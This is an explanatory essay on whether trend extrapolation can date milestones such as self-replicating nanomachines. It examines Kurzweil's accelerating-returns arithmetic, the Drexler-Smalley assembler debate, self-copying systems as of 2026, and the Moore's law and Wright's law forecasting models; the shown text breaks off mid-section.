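# Can trend data settle disputes about when transformative technologies will arrive?

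## The hundred-year forecast and the twenty-five-year reply

Technology forecasters estimate what machines will be able to do, and when. For long-range forecasts, they mostly either ask specialists for a date or use trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to years of measurements of a quantity, such as the price of a unit of computing, and extending it into the future. The two methods often give dates many decades apart. This gap matters when a technology might transform the economy or put many lives at risk, because governments and firms must decide early whether to prepare.

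A *milestone* is the event whose date is in dispute, such as the first molecule-sized machine that builds copies of itself, or the first AI that can do all of AI research. A *metric* is a quantity that people measure repeatedly, such as cost per watt. Many technologies have metrics, and their past values are seldom controversial, but people disagree about whether anyone can use a metric to predict when a milestone will happen.

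Most of that argument appears in a short exchange during a panel discussion around 2000. A Nobel laureate predicted that a milestone was a hundred years away. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that progress that would take a hundred years at the current rate would happen in only twenty-five.

### The exchange

The panel was discussing the warnings of Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that robots, engineered organisms and "nanobots" (microscopic robots) share a danger that earlier weapons lacked. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, they can copy themselves and multiply out of control. The Register (2000), a technology news site, also took destructive self-replication to be his main concern.

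Joy gave his own date, calling the breakthrough to "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product, "quite likely within the next 20 years". He reached this view through conversations with physicists, not from a trend curve for assemblers. Around 1990, physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that electronics made from single molecules had become practical. Joy expected molecular electronics to earn a great deal of money within the decade and to draw investment into the rest of the field.

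Kurzweil had helped cause the alarm. Joy traced his unease to a conversation with him in a hotel bar in 1998. They often appeared together as optimist and pessimist, including in the Hoover Institution's recorded discussion *FUTURE SHOCK* (December 2001). Kurzweil rejected Joy's proposal to give up the dangerous lines of research, but he usually defended Joy's view that the technology was feasible.

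In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) recounts that the laureate on the panel dismissed Joy's concerns by saying, "we're not going to see self-replicating nanoengineered entities for a hundred years." Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate at the rate of progress at the time, but that the rate was doubling every decade, so a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years. That implied a date of 2026, and the machines Joy feared have not appeared.

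The story comes from Kurzweil's own tellings, which vary. He names neither the laureate nor the event. The current web copy of his essay dates Joy's article to August 2004, probably a misreading of *Wired*'s issue number, 8.04. A 2004 reprint of *The Law of Accelerating Returns* gives the essay's first publication date as March 7, 2001. Kurzweil (2005) retold the exchange in *The Singularity Is Near* and added that the hundred years had matched his own appraisal of the distance. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he attributed the forecast to unnamed "people" who say such things to him. The numbers are the same in every telling. The story is therefore good evidence of how Kurzweil reasons but rather poor evidence of what the laureate believed.

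Kurzweil tells a similar story about AI. In remarks reproduced in the online compilation *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls that about 80% of several hundred AI experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 agreed with him that machines would reach human-level intelligence. They thought it would take a hundred years, while he had predicted 2029.

### Linear, exponential and superexponential growth

Kurzweil gives a psychological explanation for the laureate's mistake. Most people, he writes, hold an "intuitive linear" view of the future, assuming that change will continue at the pace they have recently experienced. He recommends a "historical exponential" view, in which the pace itself increases. The mistake is easy to make because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil adds a cause specific to experts, "scientist's pessimism", in which researchers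 are so absorbed in the difficulties of their current problem that they forget how much better their tools will be in ten years.

Growth is linear when a quantity rises by the same *amount* in each period, and exponential when it rises by the same *percentage*, which gives it a constant doubling time. In The Futurist's *Reinventing humanity* (2006), an article by Kurzweil, the contrast is between repeatedly adding a constant and repeatedly multiplying by one. Growth is superexponential when the percentage itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Three series that all start at 1 show the difference:

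| Period | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (multiply by 2) | Superexponential (multiply by 2, then 3, 4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 |

After one period all three stand at 2, and nobody could tell them apart from that much data.

Kurzweil claims that computing has grown superexponentially. By his count, the computing speed a dollar buys doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He calls this "double" exponential growth, meaning that the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially.

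He also offers a mechanism. In his model V is the computing power that a unit of money buys, and W is what engineers know about building computers. Power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁·W), and engineers add to their knowledge at a speed proportional to the power they have (dW/dt = c₂·V). Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, and that is exponential growth. Next he lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = c₂·N·V. Now the percentage growth rate climbs along with N, and the result is double exponential. (The formula he prints for this case has the square of time in its exponent, which is superexponential but slower than what his equations imply.)

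"Constant progress" can therefore mean improving by the same amount each year, which is linear, or by the same percentage each year, which is exponential. Engineers who follow a metric with a steady doubling time often mean the percentage. If a milestone needs fifty more doublings of a metric that doubles every two years, it is a hundred years away, even though growth is exponential the whole time. A laureate who had reasoned like this would not have made the linear mistake, and telling him that technology grows exponentially would give him no reason to change his date. He would have a reason to change it only if the doubling time were shrinking.

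### Converting years of progress into calendar years

Kurzweil's reply depends on an unusual unit, the *year of progress*, which is the amount of advance made in one calendar year at the rate of a reference year, here about 2000. The unit expresses a distance as a time, as when a driver says a town is two hours away at the present speed. If the driver speeds up, the distance is still two hours at the original speed, but the driver arrives sooner.

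Kurzweil does not show his working in the essay, but a simple sum reproduces his result. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, and each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end, the first ten years run at twice the reference rate and bring 20 years of progress. The next ten run at four times the reference rate and bring 40. Five more at eight times the reference rate bring another 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in 25 calendar years. Over ten decades, the same method gives 20,460 years of progress, which fits his claim that the twenty-first century will bring "on the order of twenty thousand years of progress".

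Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade overstates progress, since the rate reaches that level only at the end. At each decade's opening rate, the same hundred years of progress take about 34 calendar years. Letting the rate rise continuously avoids having to choose between the two. The formula below is an independent calculation, not Kurzweil's.

Set the rate in the reference year at 1, and let D be the number of calendar years in which the rate doubles. After t years the rate is 2^(t/D). Adding up the progress from now until year T gives

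P(T) = (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1).

Setting P(T) to 100 and solving for T gives

T = D × log₂(1 + 100 × ln 2 / D).

With Kurzweil's doubling time D of ten years, continuous growth produces 100 years of progress in about 30 calendar years, five more than he told the panel. Over the whole century it produces about 14,800 years of progress, not 20,000. His later figures are closer to the continuous calculation than to the stepwise one. In 2005 he expected the next 20 years of progress to take 14 calendar years and the 20 after that to take seven. The continuous calculation gives about 12.5 and 6.5 years, and the stepwise one gives ten and five.

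The dispute depends heavily on the choice of D, as the table shows for three distances, and hardly at all on a difference of five years either way.

| How the rate of progress changes | Calendar years for 50 years of progress | For 100 | For 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 5 years | 15 | 19 | 36 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 22 | 30 | 61 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 29 | 43 | 103 |
| Doubles every 40 years | 36 | 58 | 168 |
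| Stays constant | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Halves every 40 years | 116 | never | never |

In the "100" column, the laureate's own distance takes from just under 20 to 58 calendar years to cover, and all of those rows assume acceleration. If the rate instead halves every 40 years, total progress never exceeds about 58 years' worth at today's rate, so the milestone never arrives. Someone who accepts "a hundred years at today's rate" can therefore conclude almost nothing about the arrival date until D is known.

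As the rows show, strong acceleration reduces the effect of errors about distance on the arrival date. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, placing a milestone ten times further off than the laureate thought delays it by only 31 years. Kurzweil relies on this when dating brain-scale computing. He calculates that if he has underestimated the complexity of neurons by a factor of a thousand, the date slips by about 9 years, and by a factor of a billion, only about 24. This effect depends entirely on the assumed acceleration. At a constant rate, a tenfold error in distance produces a tenfold error in the wait.

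Kurzweil's value for D, ten years, is the doubling time of what he calls the paradigm-shift rate, the speed at which one basic technical approach replaces another. He equates this with the overall rate of technical progress. His data on computing would give quite different values. He puts the doubling time of computing power per dollar at one year in 2001. If progress means the absolute amount of computing that a dollar buys, then D is 1 and a century of progress takes about six calendar years. If progress means the number of doublings, as in the example of fifty doublings above, the relevant figure comes from the double exponential that Kurzweil fits to his twentieth-century machines. In that formula the percentage growth rate takes about 57 years to double, so a century of progress takes about 65 calendar years. These two answers, both based on his computing figures, differ by a factor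 of about ten because "rate of progress" can mean more than one thing, and the panel seems never to have settled which it meant.

### Did the laureate mean calendar years?

The most obvious objection to the reply is that the laureate may not have been using Kurzweil's unit. "We're not going to see" something "for a hundred years" sounds like a claim about calendar years. If so, he may already have allowed for faster progress, and shortening his estimate to account for acceleration would count that acceleration twice.

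If the laureate shared Kurzweil's ten-year doubling and still meant a hundred calendar years, he was placing the milestone some 14,800 years of progress away. The two men would then agree about the pace of progress but disagree about how hard it is to build a self-replicating nanomachine, and no chart of accelerating technology would narrow that disagreement. The laureate might instead have assumed milder acceleration. If he expected the rate of progress to double every 40 years, his century would contain about 270 years of progress, which would take 43 calendar years on Kurzweil's faster schedule. Kurzweil would still have grounds for an earlier date, but not for one only 25 years away.

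One of Kurzweil's own examples makes the objection harder to dismiss. In the 2005 book he recalls biochemists who in 1990 doubted that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years. They had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it, and even "with reasonable anticipated advances" they expected the whole to take a century or more. He offers this as a case of linear thinking. But at a constant rate the job would have taken ten thousand years, so the biochemists had already assumed an enormous speed-up. With their starting rate and Kurzweil's general ten-year doubling, the formula above gives 94 years, close to their estimate. Sequencing finished early because its speed grew far faster than that. With a doubling every year, the formula gives about 13 years. If Kurzweil reports them correctly, the biochemists expected the rate to increase but were badly wrong about D.

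The laureate, as quoted, was brushing off a worry, and by "a hundred years" he may have meant "not in any future we need to plan for". Few people who talk like that have a growth model in mind, and Kurzweil may well be right that many of them simply project the present. But that is a claim about how experts usually forecast, and testing it requires a record of many forecasts and their outcomes. The quickest way to find out what the laureate meant would have been to ask him, and Kurzweil does not report that anyone on the panel did.

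Kurzweil does not always use the conversion himself, either. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. With a ten-year doubling, the conversion would shorten fifty years to about 22, but Kurzweil predicted five to ten. He pointed out that researchers had achieved the effect in mice by blocking a gene in fat cells, and that drugs for humans were in development. This is a specialist's argument about one project, much like Joy's about molecular electronics, and it does not depend on whether technology in general is accelerating.

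### The argument in five premises

The reply on the panel was a sentence or two long. For data to settle a dispute like this one, the argument behind it needs at least the following premises:

1. The milestone is possible, and someone can state its distance as an amount of progress.
2. Forecasters can extend measured trends into the future.
3. Experts assume that today's rate will continue, and so they forecast too late.
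4. The rate of progress is rising.
5. A known value of some metric, the *threshold*, marks the point at which the milestone arrives.

The conclusion is that data can settle when the milestone will come.

Kurzweil argues at length that progress is accelerating and that experts overlook this. If he is right on both counts and the milestone is possible, the laureate's date is probably too late. That is useful, but it doesn't give a date. To get 25 years, Kurzweil also needs an estimate of how much work remains, and he takes it from the laureate. It is a little odd that he trusts this estimate but rejects the laureate's sense of how fast the work will go, since both presumably come from the same experience and the same guess. Kurzweil later says the figure matched his own appraisal, but that helps only if the appraisal has some basis, which he doesn't explain in either account.

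A genome has a definite length, so a biochemist who has sequenced one ten-thousandth of it can measure the remaining work in the same units as the work already done. Nobody could do this for a self-replicating nanomachine. None existed, and physicists had told Joy that one might not work; if such a machine were impossible, no rate of progress would produce it.

On the website for his 2005 book, Kurzweil concedes that nobody can reliably predict the outcome of a specific project. He claims to predict the aggregate, which he compares to a gas, where the path of one molecule is unpredictable but the temperature and pressure of the whole follow exact laws. The comparison suits a metric such as computing per dollar, to which thousands of firms contribute. It less clearly suits a first self-replicator, which looks more like the outcome of one project or a handful.

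The threshold is the weakest part of Kurzweil's case. In his exchange with the laureate, he named no metric for self-replication. Elsewhere in the 2001 essay, he predicts nanobots by around 2030 from the falling cost of computation and the shrinking size of components, which he says decreases by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each linear dimension. Anyone can measure size, and by convention a technology counts as nanotechnology once its working parts are smaller than 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). By 2006, as Kurzweil noted in The Futurist, electronics had passed below that size, though not yet in three-dimensional structures or in structures that could assemble others like themselves. He called this missing ability an essential step, and it was still unknown how long the milestone the panel had argued about would take to reach.

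## Self-replicating machines since 2001

Kurzweil's twenty-five years ended in 2026. Laboratories have now made several things that copy themselves in some way, including patterns of DNA, strands of RNA and clusters of frog cells. None looks much like the machine Joy feared. Whether any of them counts as a "self-replicating nanoengineered entity" depends on the definition of self-replication, and Kurzweil gives none in his accounts of the panel.

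### What counts as self-replication

Accounts of self-replicating machines usually start with the mathematician John von Neumann's work in the late 1940s and early 1950s. *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) describes his design as a universal computer joined to a universal constructor, which can build anything it has instructions for. The computer runs a program that directs the constructor to copy both machines and the program.

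The program is the awkward part. A set of instructions can't contain a full description of itself, because that description would have to contain another one, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this by using the instructions twice. The machine first follows them to build new hardware, and then duplicates them without interpreting them, much as a photocopier does. Suppose that A is a device that builds whatever a description specifies, B is a device that copies descriptions, C coordinates the two, and d(X) is the description of X. The self-replicator is then

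A + B + C + d(A + B + C).

A builds a new A, B and C. B copies the description, and C combines the copy with the new parts. Living cells do something similar with DNA, translating it into proteins and also copying it.

Von Neumann also imagined a robot that would do this physically, with an arm, in a "sea of parts". How hard that is depends on the parts. If they are half-finished robots that only need to click together, copying is easy. If they are single atoms, the robot has to contain something like an entire manufacturing industry. It therefore helps to separate three abilities:

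- *Copying from supplied parts*: the machine assembles its copy from components that somebody else has made.
- *Copying from raw materials*: the machine also makes the components, from simple chemicals.
- *Copying without outside control*: the machine carries its own instructions and keeps going with nobody operating it.

A machine can have one of these abilities without the others. In the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", tiny robots would build more robots from raw materials but receive their instructions from a central computer, so an operator could stop them by ending the transmission. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, recommended this design to a committee of the US Congress as a safeguard. Joy's scenario requires a machine that copies itself from materials it finds in the open, without outside control.

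One molecule-sized robot produces almost nothing, so useful output takes trillions of them, and Kurzweil expected that only self-replication would make that many affordable. Forty rounds of doubling would turn one robot into about a trillion.

### The dispute over feasibility

Kurzweil's first premise requires that the milestone be possible, which was seriously disputed for machines made of anything other than biological molecules. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler had proposed *molecular assemblers*, devices that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. His best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University and a winner of the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Smalley thought that assemblers would never work, a stronger claim than the one made by the laureate on the panel. Kurzweil does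 not identify Smalley as that laureate in his accounts.

Smalley set out his case in *Scientific American* in September 2001. Several atoms move at once in a chemical reaction, and he assumed that an assembler would need a separate "finger" to control each one. He argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit into the space, because they would also be made of atoms, and too sticky to let go of what they held.

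In 2003 Drexler replied in an open letter, which the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed that December with three further letters. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the exchange. Drexler first argued that his assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-making machines), neither had nor needed such fingers. The assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without help.

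Smalley accepted that enzymes do precise chemistry but argued that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water. They therefore can't make anything that is unstable in water, and biology has never produced silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern industry. An assembler that worked like an enzyme would have the same limits as living things, while one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that, he wrote, had eluded chemists for centuries.

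In his second letter Drexler chose the dry option. He described desktop "nanofactories" in which conveyors and positioning devices, rather than solvents and random motion, would bring molecules together. Holding the molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping potential reactants apart. He expected well-chosen reactions to run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together will usually produce a reaction, but mostly not the one you want. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

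Neither Smalley nor Drexler had the evidence to settle their argument. Smalley concluded that the idea could not work from Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy, but a missing design doesn't prove impossibility. Drexler pointed to calculations that had survived a decade of scrutiny, but nobody had tested them by building anything close to a nanofactory.

The speed of progress had very little to do with this dispute. Smalley could have accepted every curve in Kurzweil's 2001 essay without changing his position, because cheaper computing does not make an unworkable reaction work. Drexler's case did not depend on acceleration either, since the pace of progress does not affect whether a design is sound. An error in a calculation, a reaction that worked in a vacuum, or one that persistently failed could have changed either man's mind.

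Kurzweil answered Smalley mostly with existing examples. He cited a chemically powered motor that the chemist T. Ross Kelly had built from 78 atoms, a light-driven one of 58 atoms by Ben Feringa, and above all living cells, which he called the "ultimate existence proof" of molecular assembly. The motors showed that some components were possible. But Smalley had already granted that wet, biological assemblers work, so the cells did not answer his objection to dry ones.

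The US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, reviewed whether manufacturing by molecular self-assembly was technically feasible. Its committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005, according to the Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), but did not decide for either side. According to the Foresight Institute's *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee thought that biological machinery working outside cells offered a model for future manufacturing. It also found the reliability of such systems very difficult to predict, and could find no experiments to support a prediction. It recommended doing the experiments, which seems the right response to a dispute about possibility, but it gave forecasters no measure of the remaining progress needed from which to estimate a date.

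### Building with single molecules in 2026

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported some of those experiments in two preprints in 2026. They concern *mechanosynthesis*, the technique at the centre of the dispute, in which a machine forms chemical bonds by pushing molecules together in chosen positions. Merkle co-wrote both preprints, so the results come from committed supporters of the idea, and other laboratories will need to repeat them.

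*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to place carbon atoms on silicon with a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. A standard one scans a surface with a sharp metal needle. In this version, tall molecules standing on one silicon surface act as the needles, and a flat silicon chip sits above them. Each molecule carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective cap of iodine. The operators first strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip to create a reactive spot, then remove the iodine. They line up the molecule with the spot, switch off the voltage, and bring the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. When they pull the surfaces apart, the carbon pair stays on the chip.

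This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The team also attached new pairs to pairs already in place, making chains of four carbon atoms. For one eight-atom pattern, the success rates of the later steps ranged from 84% to 97%. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The team did the work in a microscope at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero.

The companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a direct test of Smalley's objection. The team pressed the same molecules against bare silicon with no prepared reactive spots. The carbon pair transferred in only 107 of 197 attempts, about 54%. Often the molecule pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. The bond that had to break was almost exactly as strong as the new bond that had to hold, so small differences in the approach could change the outcome.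 The team could aim for a particular arrangement only if it took about five steps or fewer.

Simply pushing molecules together often gave the wrong reaction, as Smalley had predicted. But Drexler had written that the remedy was to change the conditions or the molecules, and doing so worked. When Blue and colleagues replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened its legs, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at the less extreme temperature of 77 kelvin. The reactions used no water or enzyme, so these results count against Smalley's claim that precise chemistry needs an enzyme-like helper in a liquid. They count much less against his remark about a very short list, because the list so far consists of adding carbon pairs and removing silicon or hydrogen atoms. The tools, the chip, the microscope and the instructions all come from outside, and nothing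 on the chip builds anything.

### What can copy itself by late 2026

The artificial systems that do copy themselves come mostly from biology and chemistry, and they differ widely in how much help they need.

| System | Year | Material it needs | Help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of RNA enzymes | 2009 | Four ready-made pieces of RNA | A fresh supply of pieces |
| Pattern of DNA tiles | 2011 | Ready-made DNA tiles | Heating and handling between rounds |
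| Minimal bacterial cell | 2016 | A rich broth of nutrients | A protected culture |
| Xenobots | 2021 | Loose living frog cells | New cells for each generation |
| Short RNA enzyme | 2026 | Ready-made three-letter pieces of RNA | Separate reactions for the two halves of the copying cycle |

In 2009 Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce, at the Scripps Research Institute in California, reported two RNA molecules that each join two pieces of RNA to make the other. The pair multiplied for as long as the researchers supplied new pieces. In 2011 a group at New York University reported a system that used small tiles of folded DNA. A row of seven tiles served as a template for a matching row, which then served as a template for a copy of the original. The tiles are nanoengineered and the pattern copies itself, but the researchers made every tile and separated the rows by heating.

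The xenobots are much larger, at up to about a millimetre across. They are clusters of frog cells that swim around a dish and sweep loose cells into piles, and some of the piles grow into new swimming clusters. This looks like von Neumann's robot in its sea of parts, but each part is a living cell, far more complicated than anything the xenobot does to it, and the process dies out after a few generations.

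In the newest result, from early 2026, Philipp Holliger's group in Cambridge, England, reported an RNA enzyme only 45 letters long that can assemble both its complementary strand and a copy of itself from three-letter pieces. Each reaction yielded about 0.2% of the possible product after 72 days, and the team has not yet joined the two reactions into a continuous cycle.

Only the minimal cell copies itself from raw materials without outside control. The J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made it by writing a bacterial genome of 473 genes, the smallest of any cell that could then grow on its own in the laboratory, and putting it into an existing bacterium. The cell makes its own proteins and membranes from nutrients, then divides. But the designers wrote only its genome. The first ribosomes and the first membrane came from the host bacterium, and the new cell still makes kinds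 of parts that had already evolved.

Mirror bacteria would come closer to what the panel was discussing. These are hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, so scientists would have to build the essential machinery rather than take it from an existing cell. A mirror bacterium could copy itself from simple nutrients without outside control, and it might escape the immune defences and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in the journal *Science* estimated that the ability to make one was probably at least a decade away, or about 2034 at the earliest, and would need large investments and major technical advances. They gave no latest date and urged researchers not to make one.

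### Scoring the two forecasts

Under the loosest definition of a self-replicating machine, both forecasts were already wrong on the day of the panel. In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski had reported a short DNA-like molecule that helped join two supplied halves into copies of itself, and genetic engineers had been growing altered bacteria since the 1970s. The laureate presumably knew about engineered bacteria, so he must have had a stricter definition in mind.

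The DNA tiles met the definition in 2011 if it requires only a designed nanoscale structure that copies itself from supplied parts. That was fifteen years before Kurzweil's date and about ninety before the laureate's. By October 2026, nobody had built a nonbiological machine that copies itself from raw materials, even under outside control. A machine that does this without outside control is even further off. Because the panel was arguing about Joy's fear of runaway machines, this strictest definition is the fairest one for judging the forecasts, and under it Kurzweil's twenty-five-year forecast was wrong.

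Kurzweil's other dates from the period are similar, though they refer to nanotechnology in general rather than to a first replicator. In April 2003 he told Congress that "ubiquitous nanotechnology" was two to three decades away, or between 2023 and 2033. That December he wrote of "full-scale nanotechnology in the 2020s". In the Soft Machines essay *The slow road to digital matter*, the physicist Richard Jones recalls that in 2005 Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" by about 2025, and judges Drexler's programme "largely unrealised". Kurzweil's 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* puts nanorobots in the 2030s. Some of these dates have not yet passed, and the continuous version of his own calculation, which gives 30 years rather than 25, runs until about 2031. But a replicator within five years would have to come from a field whose largest published carbon pattern has 18 atoms.

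The miss is weaker evidence about the laureate's date. Both forecasts can be modelled as a constant yearly chance of the milestone arriving, with an average wait of 25 years for Kurzweil and 100 for the laureate. The chance of seeing nothing in the first 25 years would then be about 37% on Kurzweil's view and 78% on the laureate's, so the milestone's absence favours the laureate by roughly two to one. On Smalley's view the chance was 100%, so the same evidence slightly favours "never" over "a hundred years". Someone who had predicted 2040 would also have expected to see nothing by now.

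Kurzweil's missed forecast also doesn't show which part of his reasoning was wrong. Jones considers three explanations for the slow progress. Some supporters of molecular nanotechnology blame a hostile scientific establishment, and Drexler wrote in 2003 that a false belief that it was impossible had held back American work. Jones finds this unconvincing, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a career and because scientists in China were not bound by an American quarrel. He gives more weight to the second explanation, practical difficulty. In 2005 he listed six obstacles to the programme, and he has seen little progress on them since. The third explanation is that Drexler drew the wrong lesson from biology. Cells work in warm, wet conditions with constant random motion, and they rely on self-assembly and on molecules that change shape, which have no counterpart in ordinary mechanical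 engineering.

If hostility was the problem, the estimated distance may have been about right and the effort too small. If Jones is right about biology, the distance along Drexler's route was much longer than a hundred years of progress, or the route was a dead end. Drexler now puts his hopes in proteins, which he had proposed as a starting point in 1981. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, published in AI Prospects, he writes that AI tools for protein design have ended "40 years of disappointing progress". He adds that the chain of developments still needed "remains long", and he gives no date.

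People may also decide not to build the technology being forecast. The nanofactories Drexler described in 2003 could make more nanofactories, but he said explicitly that they would involve no roaming, replicating nanobots. In his testimony, Kurzweil supported a Foresight Institute guideline against building anything that can replicate in a natural environment. If engineers follow that guideline, they will never reach the strict milestone, however capable they become, and a forecast based on capability alone will be wrong for a reason unrelated to the rate of progress.

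### Was anyone measuring progress towards a replicator?

Kurzweil's closest thing to a metric was miniaturization, which he called the "most relevant trend" for the congressional hearing on nanotechnology. He gave several rates for it. In his April 2003 testimony he kept the 2001 essay's factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, but by that December he had lowered it to about 4. Kurzweil (2007) gave a factor of 100 per decade in volume, or about 4.6 in each dimension. Over 25 years these rates would shrink a part 100 nanometres wide to between about 1.3 and 3 nanometres, or roughly six to thirteen silicon atoms across. The differences hardly matter, because at any of these rates parts would shrink to a few atoms across within a few decades.

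Size doesn't measure the ability to self-replicate. Bacteria copy themselves well, though they are several hundred nanometres across or more. Electronics had already passed the 100-nanometre mark by the time of the testimony without producing a replicator, and a chip with parts a few atoms wide is no closer to building another chip than its larger predecessors were. The trend couldn't show how long the missing steps would take.

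Researchers could record more relevant quantities, such as what share of its own parts a machine can make, how many generations it lasts without help, or how many building steps it completes in a row without a mistake. Nobody seems to have kept a long series for any of them. The preprints from Ottawa do give a starting value for the last: Cowie and colleagues failed about once in 15 placements of carbon pairs. Kurzweil expected a nanobot to contain hundreds of thousands to millions of atoms, and even a machine of 100,000 carbon atoms would take 50,000 such placements. By a rough calculation, a builder with no means of repair could fail no more than about once in 72,000 placements to have an even chance of finishing that machine without a mistake.

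The failure rate would have to fall by a factor of nearly 5,000, or about twelve halvings. Error correction would relax that requirement, and Blue and colleagues have already used it to remove some stray silicon atoms. A replicator would also need more than accuracy. If the failure rate halved every two years, reaching this target would take about 25 years, and if it halved every eight years, about 98. One measurement of the failure rate is not enough to tell which rate of improvement is closer to the truth.

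## How far measured trends can be extended

Many technologies, unlike the placing of carbon atoms, have decades of measurements, mostly of cost. Kurzweil's second premise is that forecasters can extend such trends. Researchers test this by *hindcasting*, which means making a forecast using only the data available at a past date and then comparing it with what happened.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

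Gordon Moore, a former head of the chipmaker Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The *generalized Moore's law* applies the same pattern to the cost of any technology, which is supposed to fall by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt).

Here p is the cost of one unit, t is time in years, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. No term in the formula depends on people's actions.

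*Wright's law* predicts cost from cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, rather than from the date. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft manufacturing, proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing. If every factory closed for ten years, costs would keep falling according to Moore's law but not according to Wright's.

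Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies by using earlier data to predict later costs. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past costs well, but its errors in predicting later costs were so large and erratic that the team dropped it from the comparison. A close fit to the past is therefore poor evidence that a curve will forecast well.

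An argument Devendra Sahal made in 1979 explains the near-tie. Suppose that cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by a constant percentage each year, about 11%, as it would under Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues found that cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, so their data could hardly distinguish the two laws.

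In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) worked out when Moore's law and Wright's law would differ in forecast accuracy. If production grows at a steady rate, the two laws have the same expected forecast error. Wright's law can do much better only where production growth has varied a lot from year to year, and for most of the 51 products they studied it had not. Their hindcasts also used the true figures for later production, which a real forecaster would have to predict as well. Moore's law is therefore more convenient for predicting when something will happen. Wright's law is more useful to a government deciding whether to subsidize production, provided that higher production lowers costs and it isn't just that low prices raise production.

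An extrapolated date includes an assumption about future effort. If production growth is the real cause of falling costs, as Wright's law suggests, costs will keep falling at their past rate only while production keeps growing as it has.

### Forecasting with a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, wanted to know how wrong a Moore's law forecast is likely to be. Their model uses y, the natural logarithm of cost, because equal percentage changes in cost are equal steps in y. Each year y moves by a constant amount plus a random shock:

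y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

The constant μ is the *drift*. With a drift of −0.10, a technology gets about 10% cheaper in a typical year. The shocks n(t) average zero and have a standard deviation of K, the yearly noise.

Most earlier work drew a straight line through the logarithm of cost and treated each departure from it as temporary, so that after an expensive year the cost should return to the line. In a random walk the shocks are permanent, so the forecaster starts again from the new, higher cost.

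To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond average the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, multiply it by τ, and add the result to the latest value of y. Only the first and last costs in the window affect this average, because everything in between cancels out. The expected squared error of the forecast, in logarithms, is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift. The forecaster estimates it by averaging m noisy changes, so the estimate is slightly wrong, and the forecast repeats that error every year. The squared error from this source therefore grows with the square of τ, though a longer record reduces it. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate K. It equals 2 for five yearly changes and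 is close to 1 for thirty.

The two terms in the last bracket are equal when τ equals m. When a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, a wrong estimate of the trend is therefore a larger source of expected error than random changes during the forecast period.

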